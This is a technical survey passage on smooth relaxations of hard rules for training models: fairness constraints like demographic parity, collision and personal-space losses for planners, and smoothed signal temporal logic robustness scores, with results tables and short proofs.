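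Enforcing parity reduced accuracy far more on some other datasets. On Adult, the simple model with the linear relaxation and SearchFair's flexible model both had a 24% error rate, the same as predicting a low income for everyone. A constant prediction like this satisfies demographic parity perfectly. On Communities and Crime, SearchFair's error rate was 32%, compared with 14% without a constraint and 34% for a constant prediction.

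Better tuning can make some of the linear relaxations fairer. In the main experiments, Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation strength for accuracy alone. When they chose the fairest setting among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the linear relaxations became as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with the simple model. This improvement is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the relaxations themselves work, because the fairness may come from the choice of settings.

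### People far from the threshold

Yao and colleagues call the true gap minus the relaxed gap the *surrogate-fairness gap*. It is the relaxation gap applied to a difference in rates. Constraining the relaxed gap does not limit the surrogate-fairness gap, which accounts for the entire 50-point difference in the example with the linear relaxation. The surrogate-fairness gap equals the difference between the relaxation's average errors in the two groups, so it is zero if those averages are the same.

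Unbounded relaxations such as the linear one and the hinge are especially sensitive to people with extreme scores. Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on three datasets and found that these *large-margin points* made up 7.61% of the test data in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and 0.82% in Bank Marketing, which records whether customers took up a deposit offer. The classifier accepted almost all of these people, so a few very high scores in one group can hide a low acceptance rate among the rest of that group.

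Their remedy is a *general sigmoid*, σ(wf(x)), which is the usual sigmoid with temperature T = 1/w. They chose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 based on fairness on validation data. The table gives the average size of the true gap on test data, with accuracy in brackets.

| Relaxation | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.182 (83.8%) | 0.192 (91.0%) | 0.281 (66.6%) |
| Linear | 0.060 (81.0%) | 0.037 (89.2%) | 0.039 (63.6%) |
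| Hinge | 0.051 (80.8%) | 0.035 (89.1%) | 0.033 (62.5%) |
| Sigmoid, T = 1 | 0.033 (80.2%) | 0.021 (88.9%) | 0.034 (62.9%) |
| General sigmoid | 0.029 (80.5%) | 0.014 (88.9%) | 0.030 (62.7%) |

The general sigmoid had the smallest average gap of these relaxations on all three datasets, but most of the improvement came from using any relaxation at all. On Adult, the general sigmoid's gap was half the linear relaxation's. On the other two datasets, its lead over the linear relaxation was no larger than the variation between runs. All the classifiers were linear, so the linear relaxation's decent results fit Lohaus and colleagues' finding that it works better on simple models.

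Yao and colleagues also tried to reduce the remainder directly. Their *balanced surrogate* multiplies one group's relaxed values by a factor and repeatedly adjusts that factor so that the relaxed gap matches the true one. On Adult, this reduced the true gap from 0.060 to 0.053 for the linear relaxation but increased it from 0.029 to 0.037 for the general sigmoid.

### What a tight relaxation guarantees

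If a bounded curve gives every accepted person a relaxed decision of at least 1 − γ and every rejected person one of at most γ, each group's relaxed acceptance rate is within γ of its true rate. If the relaxed gap is at most ε, the true gap is then at most ε + 2γ. In the eight-person example, γ is 0.27 at T = 1, so the relaxed gap of 0.12 guarantees only that the true gap is below 0.66. At T = 0.2, γ is 0.007 and the bound is 0.503, close to the true gap of 0.5.

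Khatti and colleagues give the bound as ε + γ, but they drop a factor of two in the proof. If every relaxed decision is 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B, then γ is 0.3 and the relaxed gap is 0.4. Their bound is 0.7, but the true gap is 1. Yao and colleagues give a bound of ε/2 + γ, which fails for the sigmoid because their proof assumes a curve that equals 0 at the threshold, where the sigmoid equals 0.5. The corrected bound still supports using bounded curves, since a linear relaxation has no comparable limit on its error.

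A small γ requires every score to be far from the threshold, but a sharp curve gets its gradient from scores near it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves a bound that allows scores near the threshold as long as they do not cluster there. Suppose the scores are probabilities, the threshold is 0.5, and the density of scores within a distance h of the threshold is at most D. Then the relaxed and true gaps differ by at most 4DT ln 2 + 2e^(−h/T). For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, this bound is about 0.14 at T = 0.05 and 0.03 at T = 0.01.

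Averaging the predicted probabilities directly has no such guarantee. With a decision threshold of 0.5, if everyone in group A has a probability near 0.51 and everyone in group B has one near 0.49, the averages differ by about 0.02 while the true gap in positive prediction rates is 1. If the probabilities are 0.95 in A and 0.55 in B, the averages differ by 0.40 while the true gap is 0, so no constant multiplier can correct both errors.

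Kim and colleagues prove that if their ramp narrows at a suitable rate as the dataset grows, the classifier with the lowest loss under the relaxed constraint satisfies the original rule in the limit. However, an optimiser may not find that classifier.

### Small groups and sampling noise

Even an exact count of the gap between group rates can be misleading when the groups are small. Yao and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the counted gap can be as large as ½√(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. For two groups of four, that is about 35 percentage points, so a 50-point gap could easily be chance. Training a model to remove that gap might reduce accuracy without making the model any fairer to new people.

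*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* therefore penalises mainly the part of a relaxed gap that exceeds what sampling noise could plausibly explain. Its method, SAFER, treats the noise threshold as a constant when computing the gradient. This prevents training from lowering the loss by increasing the estimated standard error instead of reducing the gap, which could happen if the loss divided the gap by that error. With many small subgroups, SAFER balanced fairness and accuracy better than the methods it was compared with.

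### Tight relaxations as constraints

Khatti and colleagues impose the relaxed rule as a constraint on training instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Their rule requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least a fraction r of the higher one. In US employment law, the "four-fifths rule" sets r at 0.8. At each step, their algorithm approximates the loss with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones, then solves this simpler problem to find the next update.

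They tested this on Adult and on Law School, a dataset of law students with race as the sensitive attribute. Without scaling, the smoothed ramp came close to the requested ratio, but the sigmoid fell well short, probably because the networks' outputs lay between 0 and 1. If the threshold was 0.5, the unscaled sigmoid could only range from 0.38 to 0.62, so the relaxed ratio could not fall below 0.61, however unequal the decisions were. After they multiplied the inputs by 50, equivalent to T = 0.02, both curves closely matched the requested ratios.

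With r = 0.8 and the smoothed ramp, accuracy was 90.1% on Law School and 81.4% on Adult, compared with 89.1% and 75.6% for always giving the more common answer. Adult is the harder test because the ratio between the groups' true rates of high income is only 0.36, compared with 0.78 for the positive outcome in Law School. When Khatti and colleagues added a second fairness constraint, accuracy on Adult fell to 75.7%, which suggests the model met both constraints by predicting high income for almost nobody. These figures are for training data, but results on test data were similar.

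Penalties were harder to control. On Law School, a heavier penalty did not always produce a fairer model, and on both datasets finding the weight for a particular ratio took trial and error. The covariance proxy was hard to control even as a constraint, because there was no simple way to tell which covariance limit would produce a ratio of 0.8.

### Easier training or a closer match

Convex relaxations make training easier, but they can approximate the original rule poorly. When the prediction loss and the constraints are both convex, every local minimum is global, and algorithms can have guaranteed convergence rates. Tight relaxations follow the rule more closely, but they are not convex, so an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution or in a nearly flat region.

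On the Adult dataset, Khatti and colleagues' training runs on a laptop averaged 149 minutes with the covariance proxy, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed ramp. On the smaller Law School dataset, with a simpler model, all three took about 11 minutes.

Researchers still use convex relaxations. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) tests an optimiser on COMPAS by replacing the sigmoid in a fairness constraint with unbounded convex curves. The results are evidence about the optimiser's speed, not about the fairness of the decisions. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) uses differences in mean scores because they are tractable. It notes that equal means do not imply equal decision rates and that a lower penalty may not reduce the true gap.

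*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) instead builds the constraint into a layer of the network. This works for rules about average outputs, but demographic parity for yes-or-no decisions needs an indicator function, which makes the layer neither convex nor differentiable. A convex substitute would restore both properties, but the fairness guarantee would then apply only to the substitute. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted method for training deep networks under constraints. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, they built a benchmark from US census data to compare candidate methods, including three recent algorithms that no one had implemented before.

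## Distance and collision rules: turning separation into a loss

A collision check returns yes or no, but the distance it tests changes smoothly as a vehicle moves. Engineers build most collision losses from that distance. They measure the separation between two bodies, or between a body and a boundary, and subtract it from the required distance to get the margin z. They then pass z through a smooth penalty function and combine the penalties over all moments and all other road users.

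### Measuring separation

For two round robots, the separation is the distance between their centres minus their two radii. Cars are closer to rectangles, so Ye and colleagues' driving planner computes a signed separation between rectangles, which is positive when they are apart and negative when they overlap. The sign matters because the ordinary distance between two overlapping shapes is zero however deep the overlap. For fixed obstacles, planners often use a *signed distance field*, a grid that stores the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle edge, with negative values inside obstacles.

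Some losses instead use the area of overlap, which can stay constant as the cars move in a severe collision. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, overlap at right angles like a plus sign. They share a 2 m square, and moving either car 10 cm in any direction leaves the shared area at 4 m². The area therefore gives no gradient there, while the signed separation still does.

### From a margin to a penalty

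The required distance can depend on speed. Ye and colleagues use

d_safe = 0.5 + 0.8c + c²/(2 × 4),

where c is the speed in m/s at which the gap is closing, 0.8 s allows for reaction time, and 4 m/s² is the assumed braking. The required gap is 0.5 m when c is zero and about 7.6 m when c is 5 m/s. A 7 m gap at that closing speed therefore counts as a violation in training, although the cars are nowhere near touching.

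The penalty for a margin z is

φ(z) = [(1/10) ln(1 + e^(10z/σ))]²,

where σ is a typical size for a violation of that rule, such as 0.5 m for clearance or 1 m/s for speeding. This is a squared softplus with a temperature of σ/10, divided by σ². For clearance, the penalty is about 0.005 at the limit, 1 for a 0.5 m shortfall and 4 for a 1 m shortfall. Dividing by σ removes the units, so being half a metre too close costs about the same as driving 1 m/s too fast.

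### Adding up moments and road users

How the penalties are combined can change the rule more than the choice of curve does. Suppose one robot intrudes by 0.5 m at one of 100 time steps, and another intrudes by 0.05 m at all 100.

| Measure | One intrusion of 0.5 m | 100 intrusions of 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|
| Violation count | 1 | 100 |
| Mean intrusion (m) | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Mean squared intrusion (m²) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
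| Sum of squared intrusions (m²) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum intrusion (m) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Soft maximum, γ = 50 (m) | 0.41 | 0.05 |

All these measures are zero for a path with no intrusions, but they rank imperfect paths differently. The count and the mean are lower for the path with the single deep intrusion, the maximum is lower for the path with the hundred shallow ones, and the squared measures are the same for both.

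The sum and the mean also differ when runs vary in length. If the first robot waits somewhere safe for another 100 steps, its mean squared intrusion halves while the sum stays the same, so training on the mean can reward unnecessary waiting.

The maximum suits a rule that forbids any intrusion, and temporal-logic scores use it for the same reason. But its gradient reaches only the worst moment, so training ignores every other violation until that one improves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSDF-Diff*, use a smooth version,

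v = (1/γ) ln[(1/N) Σ e^(γrᵢ)],

where rᵢ is the intrusion at point i, or zero if there is none, N is the number of points and γ is a sharpness setting. In the example, the slope of the mean squared intrusion at the 0.5 m violation is only 0.01, because the average divides it by 100. The slope of v there is almost 1.

Li and colleagues trained a *diffusion planner*, which generates a path by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Their loss includes both the mean squared intrusion and v, so that averaging does not hide brief but severe collisions. The weight on v rises whenever the running average of v stays above a tolerance, and the weight never falls.

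With γ = 50, v is much larger than the mean intrusion only for fairly deep collisions. The maps are 2 units wide, each path has 64 points, and the required clearance is 0.02 units. If one point touches an obstacle's edge, v is about 0.0005, less than twice the mean intrusion. If one point is 0.2 units too close, v is about 0.12, or 37 times the mean.

The original rule in the tests required every point on a path to keep the full clearance. Adding the v term raised the average success rate from 60.7% to 65.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from one map, where success rose from 58.5% to 71.1% over 1,000 start and goal pairs. On the other two sets of maps, success went from 86.2% to 86.1% and from 37.4% to 38.6%. The version without v also lacked the rising weight, so some of the gain may come from a heavier penalty rather than the soft maximum. A slower classical method, which searches for a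 path and then optimises it, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Averaging over road users causes the same dilution. If a car is about to hit one of 20 nearby vehicles, a plain average divides that penalty by 20. Ye and colleagues ignore vehicles more than 20 m away and combine the remaining collision penalties with a *softmax-weighted mean*, which gives larger penalties exponentially larger weights. With their sharpness setting of 8, one penalty of 1 among 99 zeros produces a mean of about 0.97, compared with 0.01 for a plain mean. They use plain means for their other rules.

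### Balancing collisions against other rules

Ye and colleagues' planner has six rules, covering collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, the physical limits of the car, comfort and progress towards the goal. Their raw costs differ in size, so one rule could dominate the gradient. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues divide each cost Jᵢ by its own running average sᵢ and train on

L = L_diffusion + 0.004 Σ wᵢJᵢ/sᵢ,

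where L_diffusion is the planner's usual loss for imitating human driving and wᵢ is the weight of rule i, from 0.5 for physical limits to 2.5 for collisions. The gradient calculation treats sᵢ as a constant. If a rule's average cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the multiplier 1/sᵢ rises from 10 to 100, so training keeps pushing on violations as they become rare.

They started from an existing diffusion planner and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. The table gives scores out of 100 on the hard scenarios of nuPlan, a driving benchmark, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Higher is better in every column.

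| Planner | Collision | Time to collision | Staying on the road | Speed limit | Comfort | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.95 | 79.78 | 94.85 | 97.39 | 85.29 | 92.65 | 68.94 |
| Fine-tuned without rules | 88.42 | 81.62 | 95.96 | 98.37 | 86.03 | 90.44 | 69.20 |
| Rules, not normalised | 85.11 | 77.57 | 93.75 | 95.93 | 84.56 | 93.38 | 67.78 |
| Rules, normalised | 92.10 | 83.46 | 95.59 | 98.29 | 85.29 | 90.07 | 70.62 |

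The collision score rose by about 5 points, of which 1.5 came from fine-tuning alone. Without normalisation, training on the rules gave a worse collision score than not using them. The collision rule was the only one with a clear benefit, since the scores for road position, speed, comfort and progress were all slightly lower than after fine-tuning without rules. Ye and colleagues report fine-tuning results from one random seed, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

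The collision score also improved on two easier sets of scenarios, from 94.06 to 96.36 and from 92.98 to 94.01. On the second set, the car made less progress and its overall score fell from 82.70 to 81.37. Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the planner unchanged and applying the collision gradient while it generated each path. On the hard scenarios, this lowered the collision score to 76.65.

### Training on the model's own trajectories

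Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, found a weakness in the usual way of training diffusion models on rules. The model is trained on real trajectories with noise added. At low noise, these are almost valid, so the violation loss is close to zero. But when generating trajectories, the model starts from pure noise, and violations that arise early can persist until little noise is left. Li and colleagues give their rule the most weight at low noise, because the predicted path is most reliable there, but that is also where Liang and colleagues found the weakest training signal.

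One method runs the whole generation process during training, measures violations in the finished trajectory, and backpropagates through every step. For driving, the off-road loss is the squared distance from the road to whichever corner of the car is farthest outside it, and the collision loss is the area of overlap between two cars. Neither includes a safety distance, so both are zero as soon as the car obeys the rule. As violations become rarer, the method raises the weight on these losses to keep them as large as the ordinary training loss.

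They tested the method on recorded traffic at four locations. A three-second prediction breaks the original rules if the main car leaves the road or hits another vehicle at any point. Each cell shows the result for the original model, then for the fine-tuned one. The last column is the largest sideways movement of any car between two frames, in metres.

| Location | Off-road rate (%) | Collision rate (%) | Sideways movement (m) |
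|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lanes, Germany | 9.03 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.00 | 0.41 → 0.43 |
| Roundabout, Germany | 23.92 → 1.22 | 1.70 → 0.01 | 0.49 → 1.06 |
| Intersection, US | 1.36 → 0.05 | 1.54 → 0.00 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Roundabout, US | 9.32 → 0.25 | 1.37 → 0.06 | 0.47 → 0.75 |

Violations fell by more than 90% everywhere, but at the two roundabouts the cars also slid sideways more. Real cars moved sideways by at most 0.06 m on the same measure, so part of the improvement at the roundabouts probably came from motion that a real car could not make.

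A simpler experiment with ten balls bouncing in a box isolates the effect of training on complete generated trajectories. The original model produced overlapping balls in 39.82% of frames. Fine-tuning on noisy real trajectories reduced this to 2.83%, and fine-tuning the same components on generated trajectories reduced it to 0.01%. A method that only corrected violations during generation removed all overlaps, but the balls jittered and their total energy jumped from frame to frame.

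Liang and colleagues' model also computes the gradient of the violation loss at every step when it generates a trajectory. Its low violation rates therefore come from both training and correction during generation, and the model needs the road map and the violation loss whenever it runs.

### Learning the collision check

When a simulator returns only yes-or-no flags, a classifier can provide the gradient instead. Nachkov and colleagues used this approach for collisions and leaving the road. They trained the classifier on simulated trajectories labelled by the simulator, then froze it and used it while the car was driving. The car's planner predicts several possible futures, computes how the predicted risk depends on acceleration and steering, and adjusts the next actions to lower that risk. It then averages the actions from these futures, giving more weight to those with lower risk.

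| Imagined futures | Steps ahead | Gradient used | Collision rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | No | 13.80 | 7.81 |
| 1 | 20 | Yes | 13.46 | 7.37 |
| 4 | 10 | No | 6.18 | 6.41 |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | 5.05 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 20 | Yes | 5.10 | 7.82 |
| 8 | 10 | Yes | 4.42 | 7.62 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing several futures, which does not require a gradient. With four futures, the gradient lowered the collision rate by a further 1.1 percentage points and barely changed the off-road rate. Looking further ahead or using eight futures raised the off-road rate by more than one percentage point, even though the loss penalises leaving the road. This may be because the classifier predicts off-road events less reliably than collisions.

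An accurate collision classifier does not necessarily provide a useful gradient. The cars' positions fully determine the collision flag, so a perfect classifier would reproduce the step and its zero slope. Any slope comes from the classifier's uncertainty near the boundary, and because the classifier is trained only to match the flags, following its gradient may not make the cars safer.

The gradient is least reliable in situations missing from the training data. The classifier may assign a low risk to an unfamiliar collision, and gradient descent can then steer the car towards it. Nachkov and colleagues' loss multiplies the predicted probability by the simulator's collision flag, so false alarms have no effect. But near misses also add nothing to the loss, and a collision that the classifier misses adds almost nothing.

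### Personal space

A personal-space rule is a collision rule with larger bodies. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) enlarges the bodies in its collision measure to leave about 1 m of free space between a robot and a pedestrian. In one simulated case, a robot overtakes a woman who cannot see it. The robot scores 100% for resolving the conflict when it only has to avoid a collision, but 64% when it must also respect her personal space.

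In *HCSG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an indoor robot that follows written instructions. For each person within 1 m, their loss adds a penalty proportional to 1/max(d², 0.0625), where d is the distance in metres, with more weight on people in front of the robot. Before that weighting, the penalty is 1 at 1 m, 4 at 0.5 m and 16 at 0.25 m. It jumps from 0 to 1 when a person comes within 1 m, and it is constant below 0.25 m, so its gradient with respect to distance is zero when people are closest. A second term adds a fixed penalty for each collision.

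In buildings that the robot had not seen in training, it hit someone in 55% of episodes with neither term, 52% with the collision term, 50% with the distance term and 40% with both. This improvement is hard to attribute to gradients from the losses. The collision term is a count, which has no gradient, and the robot chooses its next waypoint from a list, so gradients from the distance term can't flow directly back to the policy.

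*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* surrounds each simulated pedestrian with a smooth penalty that is highest close to the person. PPO trains the robot without differentiating this penalty, so the smoothness only provides frequent, graded feedback. In one crowd scenario, the share of time within 0.45 m of a person fell from 11.1% to 6.6%, compared with 8.8% for an earlier distance-based reward. The robot's path became about 7% longer. When the penalty was stretched in each pedestrian's walking direction, the share was 11.7%, perhaps because the penalty changed abruptly whenever people turned.

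The reward depends on the change in cost between steps, so the robot loses reward when it approaches someone and regains it when it moves away. This weakens the penalty for a temporary intrusion. The study discounts rewards by 1% per step, so about 10% of the original penalty remains after a ten-step intrusion. A heavier weight on the personal-space term reduced intrusions further, but too heavy a weight made the robot reach its goal less often.

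A robot that keeps more distance from people is not always more useful or better liked. In *RESONATE*, the two controllers that generally kept the most distance completed a narrow turn in only 20% of attempts. In tight spaces, controllers based on another planning method, MPPI, spent much of their time within intimate distance of people, yet people often rated them among the best.

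## Rules about time: signal temporal logic and its smoothed scores

Many rules depend on when things happen. A robot may have to keep its distance at every moment, reach a charging dock within a minute, or stay out of a doorway until someone has left. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for such rules. It also gives each trajectory a score, called its *robustness*, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if the trajectory breaks it.

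STL formulas are built from *predicates*, comparisons such as d − 1.2 ≥ 0, which requires the distance d to be at least 1.2 m. The left-hand side is the predicate's robustness score, so it has the opposite sign to the violation margin z. The table shows how to compute a longer formula's score from the scores of its parts.

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | Minus the score of A |
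| A and B | Both hold | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | At least one holds | The higher of the two scores |
| always A | A holds at every step in a time window | The lowest score of A in the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some step in the window | The highest score of A in the window |
| A until B | B holds at some step in the window, and A holds at every step up to then | For each step in the window, the lowest of B's score there and A's scores so far, then the highest of these results |

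Formulas can be nested. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a quantity that must become positive within 5 time units and stay positive for the next 10. The score takes the quantity's minimum over the 10 units after each possible starting time, then the largest of these minimums.

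Definitions of "A until B" differ on when A must start to hold. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) requires A to hold from the present moment, while *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) requires it only from the start of the window. If A means staying out of a doorway, a robot that enters the doorway before the window opens breaks the rule under the first definition but not under the second.

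A formula's score is positive when the formula is satisfied and negative when it is violated, because minimum and maximum act on signs as "and" and "or" act on truth values. The minimum of several numbers is positive only if all of them are, and the maximum is positive if at least one is. Negating a formula flips the sign of its score. If the signs are right for the parts of a formula, they are therefore right for the whole, however deeply it is nested. A score of exactly zero is ambiguous because a formula and its negation then have the same score, and authors settle that case by convention.

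The robot passes a person at distances of 2.0, 1.3, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 m, so its step scores for the rule "always at least 1.2 m" are 0.8, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 m. The robustness is the lowest of these, −0.2 m. Its size, 20 cm, is how far the whole path would have to move away from the person to just satisfy the rule.

### Only the worst moment gets a gradient

Unlike the violation count, robustness already has a useful slope. Moving the path 1 cm away raises it from −0.20 to −0.19. But as with the maximum intrusion, only the worst step gets a gradient. Here that is the third step, although the fourth also breaks the rule. Once the third distance reaches 1.1 m, the two steps tie, and raising robustness further requires increasing both distances.

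When the system and the predicates are linear, a mixed-integer solver can find the trajectory with the highest exact robustness without using gradients, as Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) describe in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*. The solver requires an integer variable for every predicate at every time step, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Gradient methods are therefore usually needed for long or complicated tasks. They scale better but may stop at a local optimum.

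### A smooth minimum

The usual smooth replacement for the minimum of m scores a₁, …, a_m is the *log-sum-exp* minimum,

softmin(a) = −(1/k) ln Σ e^(−k aᵢ),

where k is a sharpness setting that works like 1/T. Low scores dominate the sum because their exponentials are largest. The slope with respect to each score is its share of the sum, e^(−k aᵢ)/Σ e^(−k aⱼ), so the slopes are all positive and add up to 1.

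With k = 10, the robot's score is about −0.235, compared with an exact value of −0.2. About 70% of the gradient now goes to the third step, 26% to the fourth and 4% to the second, where the robot obeys the rule by only 10 cm. The other two steps together receive about 0.2%.

The error has a simple bound. Every term in the sum is at most e^(−k min a), and one term equals it, so the sum lies between e^(−k min a) and m e^(−k min a). Taking logarithms and dividing by −k gives

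min a − ln(m)/k ≤ softmin(a) ≤ min a.

The error is largest when all m scores are equal. With k = 10, it can reach 0.16 for 5 steps and 0.46 for 100. A robot that stays exactly 1.5 m away for 100 steps has a true robustness of 0.3, but its smoothed score is −0.16, which wrongly indicates a violation. The error is on the safe side because the smooth minimum never exceeds the exact one.

The error is usually smaller when one step is clearly worse than the rest. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) proves a tighter bound of (1/k) ln(1 + (m − 1)e^(−kg)), where g is the gap between the two lowest scores. For m = 100 steps, k = 10 and a gap of 0.5 metres, the bound is 0.05 metres instead of 0.46.

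### A smooth maximum can report success falsely

The matching smooth maximum, (1/k) ln Σ e^(k aᵢ), is too high by up to ln(m)/k. Suppose a robot must at some point come within 0.5 m of its charging dock, but stays 0.7 m away for all 100 steps. Each step scores −0.2, so the exact maximum is also −0.2. With k = 10, the smooth maximum is −0.2 + 0.46 = 0.26, which wrongly indicates that the robot met the requirement.

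A smoothed score is *sound* if a positive value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the original rule. The log-sum-exp maximum is not sound. Gilpin and colleagues replace it with a softmax-weighted mean, like the one that Ye and colleagues use for collision penalties:

Σ aᵢ e^(k aᵢ) / Σ e^(k aᵢ).

A weighted mean cannot exceed its largest entry, so the robot that never reaches the dock now scores −0.2. They keep the log-sum-exp minimum, which also never exceeds the exact minimum. By induction, the score of any formula built from these two functions is at most its exact robustness. "Not" would turn an underestimate into an overestimate, so they first rewrite the formula to apply "not" only to individual predicates.

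Soundness makes the score more conservative, so it can be negative even when the robot satisfies the rule. If the robot is 0.4 m from the dock at one step and 0.7 m away at the other 99, it satisfies the rule with robustness 0.1. The weighted mean at k = 10 is about −0.15, because the 99 failed steps together outweigh the successful one. Gilpin and colleagues prove that this kind of error disappears as the sharpness increases.

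The weighted mean's slope with respect to aᵢ can also have the wrong sign, becoming negative when aᵢ is more than 1/k below the mean. With k = 10, bringing the robot slightly closer to the dock at a step more than 0.1 below the mean lowers the score, because it gives a poor step more weight. The effect is usually small, since these steps have little weight.

Welikala and colleagues compare all four ways of pairing the two kinds of function.

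| Smooth minimum | Smooth maximum | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | None |
| Log-sum-exp | Weighted mean | A positive score implies that the rule holds |
| Weighted mean | Log-sum-exp | A negative score implies a violation |
| Weighted mean | Weighted mean | None |

The third pairing is useful for testing, when an engineer searches for a trajectory that actually breaks the rule. All four pairings approach the exact score as sharpness increases.

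### Scores based on averages

Some researchers object to the exact score itself because it depends only on the most critical moment. Haghighi and colleagues compare two signals that must enter a target range within the next 10 steps. Both have a robustness of 1, although one stays in the range longer. Their *cumulative robustness* adds up the scores of all the steps that satisfy the condition, giving 2.5 for one signal and 7.5 for the other. It keeps positive and negative scores separate so that they don't cancel. Training on it favors systems that arrive early and stay, which may be useful but goes beyond what "eventually" requires.

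Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use averages while keeping the sign correct. They scale all scores to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always", their AGM score is

- (Π(1 + aᵢ))^(1/m) − 1 if every aᵢ is positive
- (1/m) Σ min(0, aᵢ) otherwise.

The first expression is a geometric mean and the second averages only the violations. "Or" and "eventually" use the mirror image.

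The robot's scores already lie between −1 and 1, so they can be used in the formula directly. The result is (−0.2 − 0.1)/5 = −0.06, and the third and fourth steps get equal gradients. For a broken "always" rule, the AGM score is minus the mean intrusion, so it dilutes brief violations, as other plain averages do.

The AGM score can also jump when a rule changes from broken to satisfied. Suppose four steps score 0.8 and the fifth rises from just below zero to just above it. The AGM score jumps from about 0 to 0.60, although the robot has barely moved. Nor does a score of 0.60 show a safe margin, since the robot is almost touching the limit. For "and" and "always", the AGM score is never below the minimum, which is the exact robustness, so Gilpin and colleagues are wrong to call it an underestimate in these cases.

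### Why no smooth conjunction has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, prove that some of these compromises are unavoidable. They consider a function A(x, y) that combines the scores of two conditions joined by "and". Besides soundness, they want two properties:

- *Idempotence*: combining equal scores returns the same score, so A(x, x) = x.
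- *Smoothness*: A has a continuous gradient everywhere.

No function can be sound, idempotent and smooth at once. Their definition of soundness is two-way, so A must be negative whenever a condition fails and non-negative whenever both hold. The proof looks at what happens near (0, 0):

1. Fix y at any positive value and let x rise through zero. The conjunction changes from broken to satisfied, so A changes sign. Since A is continuous, A(0, y) = 0.
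2. This is true for every positive y, so A stays at zero as y increases from (0, 0). The slope of A in the y direction is therefore zero there. By the same argument, so is the slope in the x direction.
3. A smooth function with two zero slopes at (0, 0) is almost flat nearby, so A(ε, ε) must be much smaller than ε when ε is small.
4. Idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a contradiction.

The result also holds for the weaker, one-way definition of soundness. In that case A(0, y) can't be positive, so neither slope at (0, 0) can be positive, but idempotence requires the two slopes to add up to 1. The argument doesn't involve time, so it also applies to differentiable logics without temporal operators.

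| Way of combining scores with "and" | Sound | Idempotent | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log-sum-exp minimum | Yes, one-way | No | Yes |
| AGM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted mean | No | Yes | Yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas also want a property they call *shadow-lifting*, which means that improving any one of several equal scores raises the overall score. The exact minimum lacks this property because the unimproved scores "shadow" the improved one. If a robot is 1.1 m from a person at five steps, increasing one of those distances to 1.2 m leaves the minimum at −0.1, so a learning algorithm that tries this change gets no higher score.

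If a smooth function treats all M conditions alike and returns the common score whenever their scores are equal, its slope with respect to each score must be 1/M where the scores are equal. This is because raising every score by ε raises the combined score by ε, and each condition contributes the same amount. Improving one of the five distances by 1 cm would then raise the combined score by about 0.2 cm.

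They designed a new function that has shadow-lifting, is sound and idempotent, and is smooth except where several conditions tie for the lowest score. It is a weighted average of the scores, and each score's weight depends on its distance from the minimum, relative to the size of the minimum. With their setting of ν = 3, the robot's score is about −0.184.

A drawback of this function is that improving one condition can lower the combined score. If one condition scores −1 and the other improves from −1 to −0.5, the combined score rises from −1 to −0.93, but it falls to −0.998 if the second condition improves further to 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any function with all their desired properties must behave this way. One of those properties is that doubling every score doubles the result.

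They tested three scores on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions. The learning algorithm tried random variations of a controller and moved towards those that scored best, so it did not use the scores' gradients. Without initial guidance, it found a feasible solution in 84% of 25 runs using the exact minimum, 60% using the new function and 48% using AGM. With weak guidance, the exact minimum and the new function succeeded in every run, and AGM in 28%. When the new function worked, it led to a satisfying path 20–25% sooner than the exact minimum. Shadow-lifting therefore seems to speed up learning, but it did not make success more likely in this test.

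### Computing the score on long trajectories

Training computes the score and its gradient thousands of times, so speed matters. An earlier library, STLCG, worked backwards through a trajectory one step at a time. STLCG++ copies the trajectory into a grid with one column per starting time. It masks the entries outside each time window and computes every column's minimum or maximum in parallel, which suits graphics processors (GPUs).

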